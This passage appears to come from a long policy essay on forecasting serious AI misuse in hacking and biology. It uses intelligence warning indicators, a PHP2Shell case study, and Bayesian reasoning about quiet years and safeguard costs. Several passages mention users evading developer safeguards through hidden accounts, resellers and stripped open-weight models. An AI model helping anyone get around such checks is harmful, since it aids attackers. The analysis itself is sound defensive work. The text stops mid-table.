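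Verifying users before granting access reduces both the number of false alarms and the number of malicious users to detect. Suppose a developer offers its best biology model to only 20,000 verified researchers, and one of the ten malicious users in the earlier example gets in. The filter might wrongly flag 1% of these researchers, ten times the earlier rate, because their normal work resembles the misuse it is meant to detect. That would produce 200 false alarms instead of 10,000, and the other nine malicious users would have no access to the model.

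Verification would also exclude many of the people for whom AI makes the most difference. In Righetti's epidemic model, people without biology doctorates account for about nine-tenths of the extra attempts that AI causes. Most of these people would have no laboratory or employer to vouch for them.

Checking someone's degree and employer is much weaker against trained insiders and governments, because it does not reveal the purpose of their work. Biopreparat's scientists had real qualifications, and so did the government anthrax researcher the FBI suspected of sending the 2001 letters. Developers can exclude whole countries, as Anthropic already does, but that also shuts out ordinary civilian scientists, who were most of the people found in its 30-day search.

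Verified access can also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic says it needs to retain some data to detect misuse, and the covert platform had hidden its users' conversations by going through a service that kept no records. A company developing a drug may have good reasons to want such a service. One approved account can also serve many people. The reseller in the poxvirus case had more than a dozen unrelated customers, and an AI developer that keeps no records would have little chance of noticing that an account was shared in this way.

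## Warning indicators for serious misuse

Reviewing accounts can turn up a suspicious user, but an attacker may use several models, or one running on his own machine, and may do much of the preparation without a chatbot. Anyone who wants to warn of a serious attack therefore has to gather small signs from many places and judge what they mean together. Intelligence agencies developed a method for this after the Second World War, when they feared a surprise Soviet attack and could see little of what happened inside the Soviet Union. From about 1948 they listed the steps an enemy would take before a war, so that analysts would recognize them when they happened. Grabo (2002) explains the method in *Anticipating Surprise*, drawing on some 25 years of using it.

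### Working back from the attack

An indicator is a step on the list, such as calling up reservists, and an indication is evidence that somebody is taking that step. Analysts compiled the lists from three kinds of knowledge. The first is what any country must do to attack, which is to supply its troops, alert or move them, and give the order. The second is the particular country's military doctrine, and the third is any habits it showed in a recent crisis. Grabo prefers crises that ended in the use of force, because otherwise nobody can be sure which steps were real preparations.

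An analyst worried about an attack by criminals or terrorists can work backward from it in the same way. To extort a hospital by locking its records, criminals have to find a way into its network, get suitable tools, break in and reach the records. An AI developer may see them asking a model for tools, and the hospital's security staff may see the break-in. A group planning a biological attack needs skilled people, materials and somewhere to work, so suppliers, landlords and neighbors may each notice something. They may not realize what it means, as when Aum Shinrikyo's neighbors reported a smell in 1993.

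The analyst then asks how often people take the same step for innocent reasons. Hospitals hire testers to break into their networks, and these testers want much the same help from AI models as criminals do. In her 1987 monograph, Grabo recommends Bayes' theorem because it makes analysts weigh each piece of evidence separately, including evidence they would rather ignore. A frightening sign can be very weak evidence if it has often appeared without an attack following, as Egypt's mobilizations had before the 1973 war.

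Analysts cannot judge a threat just by counting how many indicators on a list have appeared. According to Grabo, even a major mobilization involves only a small fraction of the listed steps, and the best intelligence service sees only some of those. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops to Cuba, and no rumor of their departure reached the West. Grabo writes that ticking off items "has never produced warning", and thinks a list may be most useful for what analysts learn by writing it.

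The agencies also gave up sorting the steps toward an attack by how far in advance they would occur. The Soviet Union took a few days to prepare to crush the Hungarian revolt of 1956, but it kept some units ready for three months before invading Czechoslovakia.

Grabo credits analysts who used indicators with predicting both the North Korean attack of 1950 and China's entry into that war, though hardly anyone believed them. Those successes are impressive, but we can't tell how reliable the method was without knowing how many attacks the analysts predicted that never came.

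### Six indicators

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the chance of two events in the next year. In one, criminals using AI do more damage than any cyberattack so far. In the other, a private group makes a serious attempt at a biological attack with AI's help. The table lists six possible indicators. In each calculation, the first percentage is the chance of seeing the indicator if the event is coming, and the second is the chance if it is not. All the percentages are invented.

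| Indicator | Who could see it | Ratio for hacking | Ratio for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing interest on criminal or extremist forums | Security firms, police | 96% ÷ 80% = 1.2 | 60% ÷ 50% = 1.2 |
| A larger share of users repeatedly making requests that a model blocks | AI developers | 90% ÷ 60% = 1.5 | 77% ÷ 70% = 1.1 |
| Skilled people using models for relevant work | AI developers, investigators | 90% ÷ 45% = 2 | 60% ÷ 50% = 1.2 |
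| Unskilled people succeeding at work that used to need training | Investigators, police | 60% ÷ 15% = 4 | 30% ÷ 5% = 6 |
| Less time between a flaw's publication and the first attack | Companies with sensors on many networks | 75% ÷ 25% = 3 | No counterpart |
| Harm beyond earlier limits | Victims, insurers, health agencies | 40% ÷ 4% = 10 | 10% ÷ 0.5% = 20 |

Forum interest is weak evidence of serious misuse because criminals discuss every new tool, and some are only selling fakes. Blocked requests and skilled use are even weaker evidence in biology than in hacking, since most of the people involved are scientists doing their jobs. Success by unskilled people is stronger evidence in biology than in hacking, because a beginner with no laboratory job has few ordinary reasons to grow viruses, whereas beginners write software all the time.

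The second indicator uses the share of users because the number of blocked requests rises whenever a model becomes more popular. Analysts need to decide details like this in advance, including how large a rise counts as a warning. Otherwise, someone who is already worried can find a rise in almost any month's figures.

Harm beyond what similar actors could cause before is the strongest indicator, but it is also the last to appear. In biology, it might be a private group making people ill with an agent that no such group had managed to produce before. That would be strong evidence that worse could follow, but it would come only after people had been harmed. Forum talk appears early enough to act on but is weak evidence. Success by unskilled people may be the best compromise between early warning and strong evidence, provided someone is monitoring for it. A beginner's malicious program that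 does nothing useful, like many of those in the Cisco Talos logs, should not count as a success.

### Two indicators from one report

Suppose the analyst starts with a 5% chance of the record-breaking cyberattack, or odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that unskilled people are succeeding multiplies the odds by 4, and evidence that attackers are exploiting flaws sooner multiplies them by 3. The odds become 12 to 19, or a 39% chance.

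Now suppose that both pieces of evidence come from a security firm's report on a single gang of beginners, who exploited a flaw within hours of the flaw being published. Anyone who sees the report will mark both indicators, so marking the second adds no information. The odds should rise only by a factor of 4, which brings the probability to 17%. If the firm then withdraws its report, the estimate should go back to 5%.

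Even separate reports can share a cause. A powerful new open-weight model would help beginners and also shorten the time to attack, whether or not a record-breaking attack followed. If, once the first indicator has appeared, the second is only 1.5 times as likely to appear when a record-breaking attack is coming as when one is not, the combined estimate is 24%.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

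PHP runs about 70% of websites. Two PHP flaws disclosed in October 2026, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a website's server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security firm Calif reported a way to do this on 11 August, during an audit that was part of an OpenAI program. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. The foundation spent the next ten weeks preparing fixes in secret with the companies that would have to distribute them.

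News of the vulnerability leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and the foundation published the fixes on 21 October. Many people expected criminals to attack websites on a huge scale before their owners could install the fixes. Japanese banks went offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*), and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

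The ratios below, which are again illustrative, show roughly how much each signal should have changed an estimate of the chance of mass break-ins within the next week or two.

| Signal, by the date it became known | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October: the flaws' catalog numbers leak | 2 | Attackers learn that PHP has serious flaws and can go looking |
| 20 October: security companies privately report suspicious activity | About 1 | Somebody is always probing PHP servers |
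| 22 October: Cloudflare has counted millions of attempts | 1.1 | Criminals automatically try any famous flaw, whether or not their attack works |
| 22 October: Amazon reports attempts that began on 17 October | 1.5 | Somebody knew early, but perhaps only a few people |
| 23 October: the security firm Unit 42 links the flaws to an attack on a European government agency | 5, then 1 | This would have been a real victim, but Unit 42 withdrew the link on 25 October |
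| 26 October: attacks have succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers | 2 | The attack works, at least on servers set up to make it easy |

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes a public quarrel caused by the private reports of 20 October. Chainguard, a software security company, published fixed versions of PHP about six hours before everyone else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said it did so because several security companies had confirmed real attacks using the flaws. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the companies had seen only probing and attempted attacks. Barnes sided with Adermann, arguing that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

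Lorenc's better argument for hurrying was that Chainguard had found one of the problems itself on 16 October, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. A researcher had already told the company that something was coming in PHP, so this doesn't show that an attacker with no hint would have found it. But after the leak every attacker had the same hint, which made the leak a better reason for alarm than the probing.

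Amazon's report shows why analysts should keep a chronology and, as Grabo advises, file each event under the date it happened instead of the date they heard about it. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak, when almost nobody outside the group preparing the fixes should have known what to try. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, inferred that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The early attempts are good evidence that some attackers had a head start, but weak evidence that a mass attack was coming, because people with a secret way into servers may prefer to use it quietly on a few valuable targets.

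Security companies also had to retract claims. Sophos reported a successful attack, but by the evening of 22 October it had written that it was seeing only a "small number of failed exploitation attempts", according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). Unit 42 later retracted a claim too. An analyst who started at 10% and gave Unit 42's claim a ratio of 5 would have gone up to 36% on 23 October and back to 10% two days later. Returning to 10% is the right response to the retraction, but only an analyst who had recorded where the 36% came from could do it.

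The decoys belonged to Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, who recorded 35 successful break-ins. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* notes that he had deliberately chosen a favorable setup. A laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 internet addresses, 171 of which had gone beyond probing and were sending attack code. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs thought this meant somebody probably had code they believed in, but he stressed that a working attack on one server is far from an attack that succeeds across many configurations.

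As of 26 October, there were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organization, though one could have gone unreported. On 30 October, Whittaker admitted that he had expected an initial wave of mass hacks that never came.

### Judging a warning after the event

In December Irei asked whether PHP2Shell had been an emergency or "mass hysteria". A quiet outcome is consistent with both. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide, which may have prevented the predicted disaster. Similarly, Google may have stopped the criminals' zero-day attack in May, but a quiet outcome doesn't show whether it did.

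Whittaker gives part of the credit to the secret preparations, which got fixes to the companies that host the most websites, and part to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. By his account, millions of websites and servers were still vulnerable at the end of October. If the attack had been easy, criminals should have broken into many of them. The lack of reports of such break-ins suggests that the difficulty of the attack mattered at least as much as the patching. This evidence is imperfect because the big hosting companies were the richest targets and had their fixes first, and some break-ins stay hidden for months.

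Ikani rejects a simple division between successful and failed warnings, which is a better way to judge the PHP case. The warnings were right about how serious the flaws were, and they reached people who could act, many of whom did. But the most alarming versions were wrong about how soon and how easily criminals could use the flaws.

A specific warning is easier to judge. "Mass exploitation is imminent" is almost impossible to score because it gives no date or threshold. Readers can check "There is a 30% chance that attackers will break into 10,000 servers by 31 October" against what happened, but a single outcome is little evidence of whether 30% was reasonable. If a forecaster gives 30% in a hundred different cases, about thirty of the events should happen.

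### False alarms

During the first winter of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings that reached the Dutch came from the deputy head of German military intelligence and were correct when he gave them. But after so many of the predicted attacks didn't happen, people stopped believing the warnings. Grabo writes that neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940.

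If attacks are rare, most warnings will be false. Suppose a serious attack happens once every five years, and a system gives a warning in 90% of the months with an attack and 10% of the months without one. Over five years, it will give an average of about six false warnings and 0.9 true ones. Each warning raises the chance of an attack that month from 1.7% to 13%. The seventh warning is as informative as the first, but officials may well ignore it after six false ones.

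Stating the 13% in each warning would help keep a quiet month from looking like a mistake. Presenting the worst case every time makes a quiet month look more like one. Grabo calls it "totally erroneous" to think, as some people do, that this is the job of warning analysts, because it would destroy their credibility.

AI is making software security alarms more frequent. From 1 July to mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. In November it fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Many of these alarms concern real flaws, but website owners who rushed to update in October and saw no attack may be slower to update next time.

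### Waiting for certainty

In the PHP case, people also took a warning too lightly. In 2024 a PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the two flaws. The security team knew that attackers might in theory exploit it, but nobody had found a way, and other problems seemed more pressing. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The team decided by consensus, could not agree, and stopped and restarted work for months. A fix became the top priority only on 11 August 2026, when Calif reported a working attack. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure", and the team is moving toward majority decisions.

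Decision-makers who wait for proof of an attack may act too late, because the proof often arrives with the attack. Waiting is natural when acting is expensive. Grabo thinks that even an estimated 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in early December 1941 would probably have led the US Navy to disperse its fleet. Decision-makers naturally want a firm yes or no. Batchelder thinks analysts can't avoid being asked for predictions, although he considers prediction the part of their work most likely to fail.

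An analyst who writes that an attack is "possible" can claim to have been right whatever happens, and a minister can read the word as permission to wait. Some agencies have tried giving such vague words numerical meanings, for example 60 to 90% for "probable". Grabo reports considerable resistance from people who think numbers are too precise for a fast-changing situation. But a range can also express that uncertainty, and it shows the reader whether the analyst means 5% or 50%.

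### Who could run a warning system

From 1950 to 1975 the US government had a Watch Committee, where several intelligence agencies met at least weekly to review signs of a coming attack. For most of that time it had a dedicated full-time staff, and it reported directly to senior intelligence and policy officials. Grabo wrote for it throughout. A similar group for AI misuse would need members who can see different steps of the misuse, because nobody can see all of them.

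A system for detecting serious misuse of AI would need to include AI developers, security firms and the police. It would also need companies such as Amazon and Cloudflare, which can see attacks on millions of websites, and health agencies, which would be among the first to notice an unusual outbreak. A government could most easily bring these groups together, since it can protect secret information and has the authority to act on a warning. It would still depend on companies to share customer records, which raises the same privacy problems as reporting individual users to the police.

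The PHP embargo shows that competitors can cooperate on a warning. Adermann says close to 100 companies took part, and the secret held for most of the ten weeks. But when some of them reported suspicious activity on the group's shared channel, Lorenc and Adermann reached opposite conclusions about what had been confirmed. A standing group would need someone assigned to check such reports and trace each one to its origin before anyone acted on it.

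It would also need to know what normal activity looks like. The second percentage in each ratio in the table of six indicators is the chance of seeing the sign when no attack is coming, and at present analysts mostly have to guess it. Developers could help by regularly publishing the share of users who repeatedly make blocked requests, including in quiet months. Delft's 50,000 attack requests are hard to interpret without knowing how many the same sensors record after any other well-publicized flaw.

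## Updating on misuse that is seen and misuse that is not

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). There is still no publicly known case of someone using a model to cause a catastrophe. How far this should lower an estimate of the danger depends on how often the analyst expected the harm and how likely anyone was to notice it.

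### A formula for quiet years

The odds form of Bayes' rule compares two hypotheses, but a yearly rate could be any positive number. The usual way to handle all the possible rates starts with a Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently at a steady average rate. If that rate is λ per year, the chance of seeing no events in t years is e^(−λt). For example, a harm that occurs once a year on average has about a 5% chance of not occurring in three years.

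Because the analyst doesn't know λ, he starts with a range of possible rates and gives some more weight than others. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to do this. Two numbers, a and b, define it, and they work roughly like an earlier record of a events in b years, so the average rate is a/b. Suppose he then learns of k events in t years, and each event that occurs has a probability d of being noticed, recognized and reported. The new average is

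new mean = (a + k) / (b + d × t)

Known events increase the top of the fraction, and time spent watching increases the bottom. Noticing a fifth of the events over three years gives as much information as noticing all of them over 0.6 years, which is why d, the fraction of events noticed, multiplies t, the time spent watching.

Here are two harms with a = 1 and three years without a known event:

| Expected rate at the start | Start | If every event is noticed | If a fifth are noticed |
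|---|---|---|---|
| Once a century (b = 100) | 0.0100 a year | 0.0097 | 0.0099 |
| Ten times a year (b = 0.1) | 10 a year | 0.32 | 1.4 |

The first harm could be a deliberate epidemic. Three years without one hardly change the estimate, because a rate of once a century already makes three such years likely. The second could be an attack in which AI shuts down a hospital's computers. The analyst expected 30 of these attacks and heard of none, so his estimate was badly wrong, even if he would have heard of only six of the 30.

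The value of d depends on what he is counting. Nobody would overlook an epidemic that killed 10,000 people, though investigators might never learn that a chatbot had helped to cause it. Failed attempts are much easier to miss. Japanese police took samples from one of Aum Shinrikyo's biological releases, but nobody tested them until years later. A record with no catastrophes is therefore more trustworthy than a record with no attempts, though attempts would give earlier evidence that people want to do the harm.

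The result also depends on why the analyst chose the starting estimate. Suppose a second analyst also expects 0.01 events a year, but because she thinks there is a 99% chance that AI doesn't help enough for anyone to succeed and a 1% chance that it makes the attack easy enough to succeed about once a year. Three quiet years cut her estimate to 0.0005, a twentieth of what it was, because they count heavily against the second possibility. The quiet record is therefore strong evidence against the claim that any angry person with a chatbot can now start an epidemic, but weak evidence against an estimate of one success in a century.

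### The rule of three

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons for complications they haven't seen yet. If none of n patients has had the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can be fairly confident that the risk of death is below 1%. The shortcut is meant for more than 30 patients. The Poisson model gives the same limit for events over time, because if the true rate were 3/t per year, there would be only a 5% chance of no events in t years.

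For three years of AI use, the upper limit is 3/3, or one catastrophe a year. If observers notice only a fifth of the events, the limit is five a year. Hardly anyone in the debate believes in rates that high, so the rule excludes almost none of the serious positions. Lowering the limit to one a century would take 300 years with no observed catastrophe.

Counting users instead of years makes the limit look more impressive without adding any evidence. Dividing 3 by 700 million users gives a tiny number, but it limits only the risk per user. Multiplying it by 700 million users gives three catastrophes again.

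The rule also ignores what the analyst knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates this with a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new one has reacted. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. If the analyst instead starts from the old dye's rate and gives it only as much weight as data from 28 patients, the best estimate is 0.022% and the upper limit is 0.11%. If the old rate is given the weight of 5,000 patients, the estimate stays close to 0.15%. When the count is zero, even starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral can give very different answers.

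A high limit can lead an analyst to underestimate a threat, even though it might seem cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for certain rare metabolic disorders in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was below 2% when calculated with the rule of three's upper limit for the false alarm rate, but 5.3% with the best estimate of that rate. Similarly, an analyst who assumes too high a false alarm rate for a warning indicator that has never appeared could take it too lightly when it does. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of uncertainty instead of putting a worst case into the calculation.

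### When the count goes up

Some misuse is common enough to count. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 cases for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 201 cases, 2.5 times the 2025 total. If the cases were independent, chance alone would give that ratio a range of about 1.9 to 3.3.

The dataset counts what people noticed and published, so the increase could come from attackers, from publishers, or from both:

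change in attacks = change in reports ÷ change in the share reported

Nobody has measured what share of AI-assisted attacks publishers reported in 2025 or 2026. If they reported 20% in 2025 and 40% in 2026, there were 400 attacks in the first year and about 503 in the second, or about 1.26 times as many. If the share instead fell from 40% to 20%, perhaps because AI use had become too ordinary to mention, attacks rose fivefold.

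Reporting delays have the opposite effect, so the 2026 figure is likely to grow. Anthropic's September 2026 report included operations from as early as December 2025, and companies will presumably keep reporting attacks from this autumn well into next year.

The increase in attacks where AI did the work itself is harder to attribute to better reporting. There were 13 such cases in 2025 and 79 so far in 2026, a yearly rate nearly seven times as high. For better reporting to explain the whole increase, the share of cases reported would have had to rise about sevenfold in a year, for instance from 10% to 70%. A change that large seems unlikely, so at least part of the increase is probably real.

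Ecologists estimate what a count has missed by comparing it with a second, independent count. If one security firm finds 60 attacks and another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists, the first firm found half of the second firm's attacks. It presumably found about half of all attacks too, which would make the total about 120. For AI misuse, the lists aren't independent. Companies tell each other about famous cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Other cases are visible only to the developer whose model the attacker used, which has the opposite effect. Still, if developers and security firms compared their unpublished lists, they could roughly estimate what share of cases gets reported instead of guessing.

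### How much a quiet year is worth

The formula treats every year alike, but AI models, their safeguards and their users have all changed since 2022.

A year in which people had only weak models is poor evidence about the misuse of strong ones. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. If OpenAI was right, the absence of such harm in 2023 and 2024 has almost no bearing on the risk from the models of late 2026. OpenAI first rated a model "Critical" for hacking in September 2026, so there are about three months of evidence on how people misuse models with that level of hacking ability.

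Safeguards also make an absence of attacks harder to interpret. Several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. If no attack followed, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. A developer can partly tell which from the requests it blocked, but outsiders can't. Either way, a lack of attacks using protected models doesn't show that an open-weight model of the same ability would be safe, because users can strip its safeguards. Many specialized biology tools have had no safeguards from the start, and Transformer points out that nobody can withdraw the ones already public. What has happened in the years since people got these tools is better evidence about unprotected AI, though mostly about tools that a beginner would struggle to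 use.

Attackers also take time to adopt a new tool. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) traces this on Dread, an underground forum, by dividing discussions of fraud into six stages. People in the early stages, learning methods and acquiring skills, were already interested in AI before ChatGPT. In the last two stages, carrying out the fraud and getting the money, nobody mentioned AI in the 58 months before ChatGPT's release. The first mentions came 18 and 27 months after it, and AI appears in only 8 of more than 1,000 events in those stages. Forum posts are an imperfect guide to what fraudsters do, since people have less reason to discuss a theft than to ask for advice. But the delay is long compared with the few years that anyone has been monitoring AI misuse.

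Adoption may not be steady, either. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) finds that much of the cybercrime underground appears skeptical of AI tools, and argues that gradual spread is too simple a description of adoption. Extremist propaganda is similar. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the AI-generated news anchor that an Islamic State branch introduced in 2024 attracted attention but did not become an established method, and ordinary video and image editing remained the main tools. If attackers adopt AI slowly and then all at once, the quiet period before the change is a poor basis for predicting misuse after it.

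An analyst can build all this into the formula by asking how many years of present conditions the past three years are worth. This table uses the harm expected ten times a year, with every event noticed and invented weights:

| Assumption | Three years count as | Estimate falls from 10 a year to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant changed | 3 years | 0.32 |
| Attackers needed 18 months to adopt the tools | 1.5 years | 0.63 |
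| Earlier models were so much weaker that the whole period is worth one year | 1 year | 0.91 |
| Safeguards stopped 90% of attacks, and the estimate is for models without them | 0.3 years | 2.5 |

If the period counts as one year of observation and observers notice only a fifth of events, the estimate is 3.3 events a year. For the harm expected once a century, these choices barely change the estimate, which stays between 0.0097 and 0.0100 events a year.

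Each correction is reasonable, but they all make the quiet record less reassuring, so anyone who wants to keep a high estimate can always find another one. The analysts who explained every empty site in Iraq by concealment could do the same. One protection is to set the weights before the next year begins. By the same reasoning, the analyst must then give future years more weight. If next year's models are three times as useful to attackers as today's and just as easy to get, a quiet 2027 should lower the estimate as much as three quiet years under present conditions would.

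### From one kind of misuse to another

Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that hacking offers a huge sample of successful and failed attacks, while she counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. It would be very useful if the hacking record could make up for the shortage of biological cases.

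Evidence of one kind of misuse can change the estimate for another only through something the two have in common. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that determined users can generally get around AI developers' safeguards. If they can, she puts the yearly chance of a serious biological attempt at 0.4%, and otherwise at 0.2%, which gives a weighted average of 0.26%. Then she reads a well-documented report of hackers getting around the safeguards, which is four times as likely if determined users can generally do so as if they can't. The report raises her 30% to 63% and her biological estimate to 0.33%. The odds of the shared cause quadrupled, but the biological estimate rose by only a quarter, because the likelihood of a biological attempt depends mostly on things other than safeguards.

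Those numbers are invented, but they help show which evidence should carry over. Hidden accounts and covert resellers are as useful to people making biological weapons as they are to hackers, so evidence that developers can't keep out banned users is relevant to both. A model's skill at planning a long project may also be useful to both. Success in exploiting software carries over much less, because hackers can try an attack thousands of times and learn at once whether it worked, whereas someone growing a virus may wait days to find out that a step failed. A fraudster's willingness to steal is also weak evidence that anyone would kill strangers for no profit.

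Terrorists' use of chatbots looks like a closer match, because it involves people who do want to kill. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, identifies at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. This is direct evidence that some violent people turn to AI for help, but it isn't evidence that AI has increased the number of plots. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so some plotters would be among them even if chatbots were useless for plotting.

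The Cambridge researcher Antonia Jülich interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who described strong enthusiasm for AI. Some said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, she acknowledges that the group's use of AI "remains conventional" but takes it as a warning about chemical and biological weapons. She is right about intent and adoption, because a group that has considered such weapons and already relies on chatbots is more likely than most to ask one for help with them.

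Her interviews can't show whether the help would be enough, and one of the stories suggests caution. A former commander of a Boko Haram faction described using AI to learn a motorcycle stunt from a film, so that fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump. Success with guns and explosives might even reduce the danger from unconventional weapons, because it gives a group less reason to spend years on a laboratory.

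### Warnings that did not come true

Skeptics conclude more broadly from the quiet years that people who keep predicting disasters that don't happen should lose credibility. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists a century of failed prophecies. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Both essays are mainly about AI destroying humanity, but the argument also applies to misuse.

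Mueller points out that today's warnings are harder to refute than Morgenthau's. If alarmists give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade and it doesn't, they can say they were "90 percent right". As with the Lugar survey, the outcome can hardly refute a single forecast of this kind. Humanity's survival would have a probability of 1 under a 0% forecast and 0.9 under a 10% forecast, so it would favor the 0% forecast only slightly.

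Repeated or stronger forecasts can lose credibility when the predicted harm doesn't occur. Suppose a warner puts the chance of an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack at 30% every year, and a skeptic puts it at 1%. Three years without an attack would favor the skeptic by nearly 3 to 1, and ten would favor him by about 32 to 1. Likewise, if a warner gives 10% to each of 40 unrelated disasters, there is only a 1.5% chance that none of them happens if the warner's numbers are right. These failures count because the same person used the same method each time. A mistake by a different person in a different field, such as Morgenthau's about nuclear war, has almost no bearing on whether a virologist is right about chatbots.

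A list of failed warnings is also a selected sample. Mueller leaves out warnings that came true, such as the American and British warnings about Ukraine in 2022. He also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's view that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If so, some of the warnings may have proved wrong because people heeded them. Morgenthau would still have been wrong, because he said nothing could be done, but a forecast that war was likely unless governments acted could have been right.

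The skeptics' argument is strongest when a warner's beliefs imply a prediction that researchers can soon test. The forecasters who overestimated how many novices would finish the core tasks in the Active Site trial were wrong about what novices could do with mid-2025 models, and they should have lost some confidence in their view. Ball's explanation fits this case badly, because the virologists among these forecasters don't sell AI, yet they were further off than the superforecasters.

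The doubters have had to revise their views on hacking. Anyone who concluded from the published cases of 2024 that talk of automated attacks was hype would have been wrong within two years. Someone who warns about AI misuse can therefore deserve more trust about hacking and less about novices in a laboratory, and scoring the two separately is better than relying on a single reputation for alarmism or good sense. Scoring requires forecasts with dates. Someone who says of each new model that it will be the dangerous one should name in advance a result that would count against that claim, such as another trial in which novices with the newest model do no better than those without it.

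## When capability alone is reason enough to act

A developer about to release a model has test results but no record of how people will misuse it, and it still has to choose how much protection to build in. A safeguard is worth its cost if

chance that the model has the dangerous capability × harm it would add × share of that harm the safeguard prevents > cost of the safeguard

For the second term, Righetti estimates that a model able to coach science graduates through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. He values each life at $8.75 million, which puts the expected loss at $105 billion a year.

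Suppose a filter would prevent half of those deaths and cost $5 billion a year in computing, staff and delayed research. If the model has the capability, the filter would prevent $52.5 billion of harm a year. The filter is therefore worth its cost when the chance that the model has the capability is above 9.5%, so the developer can justify it even if the model probably lacks the capability.

The 12,000 deaths already include an estimate of intent, because Righetti had to assume how many capable people would try. So nobody can strictly act on capability alone. What a developer can do is check whether the decision would be the same for every estimate of intent that it takes seriously. The table shows how likely the capability has to be before each safeguard is worth its cost, if each prevents half of the deaths:

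| Cost of the safeguard per year | With Righetti's attempt rates | With attempt rates ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | 0.4% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 9.5% | 95% |
| $50 billion | 95% | Never worth it |

A developer that sees a 10% chance of the capability can adopt the cheapest safeguard and should reject the most expensive one, whatever it believes about intent. Its decision on the $5 billion filter depends on that belief. The median estimates from the experts and superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's work imply about 6,000 added deaths, which would double the percentages in the middle column.

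Righetti concludes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction". He points out that tens of thousands of expected deaths a year compete for attention with natural pandemics and other causes of death, and he compares the right response to requiring seat belts rather than banning cars.

### What waiting would teach

Fraud tends to grow in visible steps. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs victims $200 million this year and doubles every year, and a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would stop half of it. The safeguard would cost more than it saves for the first four years. In the fifth, losses would reach $3.2 billion and the safeguard would save $1.6 billion. A developer can therefore watch the losses rise and add the safeguard in the fifth year without losing anything by waiting.

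An epidemic may arrive suddenly, so a year without one is little evidence of safety. The first clear real-world evidence of the danger could be a few million deaths. For this kind of harm, waiting is useful only if someone is running tests in the meantime.

For hacking, capability alone may or may not be reason enough to act. Most attacks hit one victim at a time, but the 2017 NotPetya attack spread around the world within hours and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

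The value of waiting also depends on which step a developer can undo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch on a filter today, test the model for six months, and switch the filter off if the results are reassuring. It would learn nothing more by delaying the filter. But a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so waiting for test results before release has more value.

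Suppose an open-weight model would bring $15 billion of benefits a year for three years, until better models replace it. There is a 10% chance that it would also add Righetti's $105 billion of harm a year, and a six-month test would settle whether it does:

| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $45 billion | $31.5 billion | $13.5 billion |
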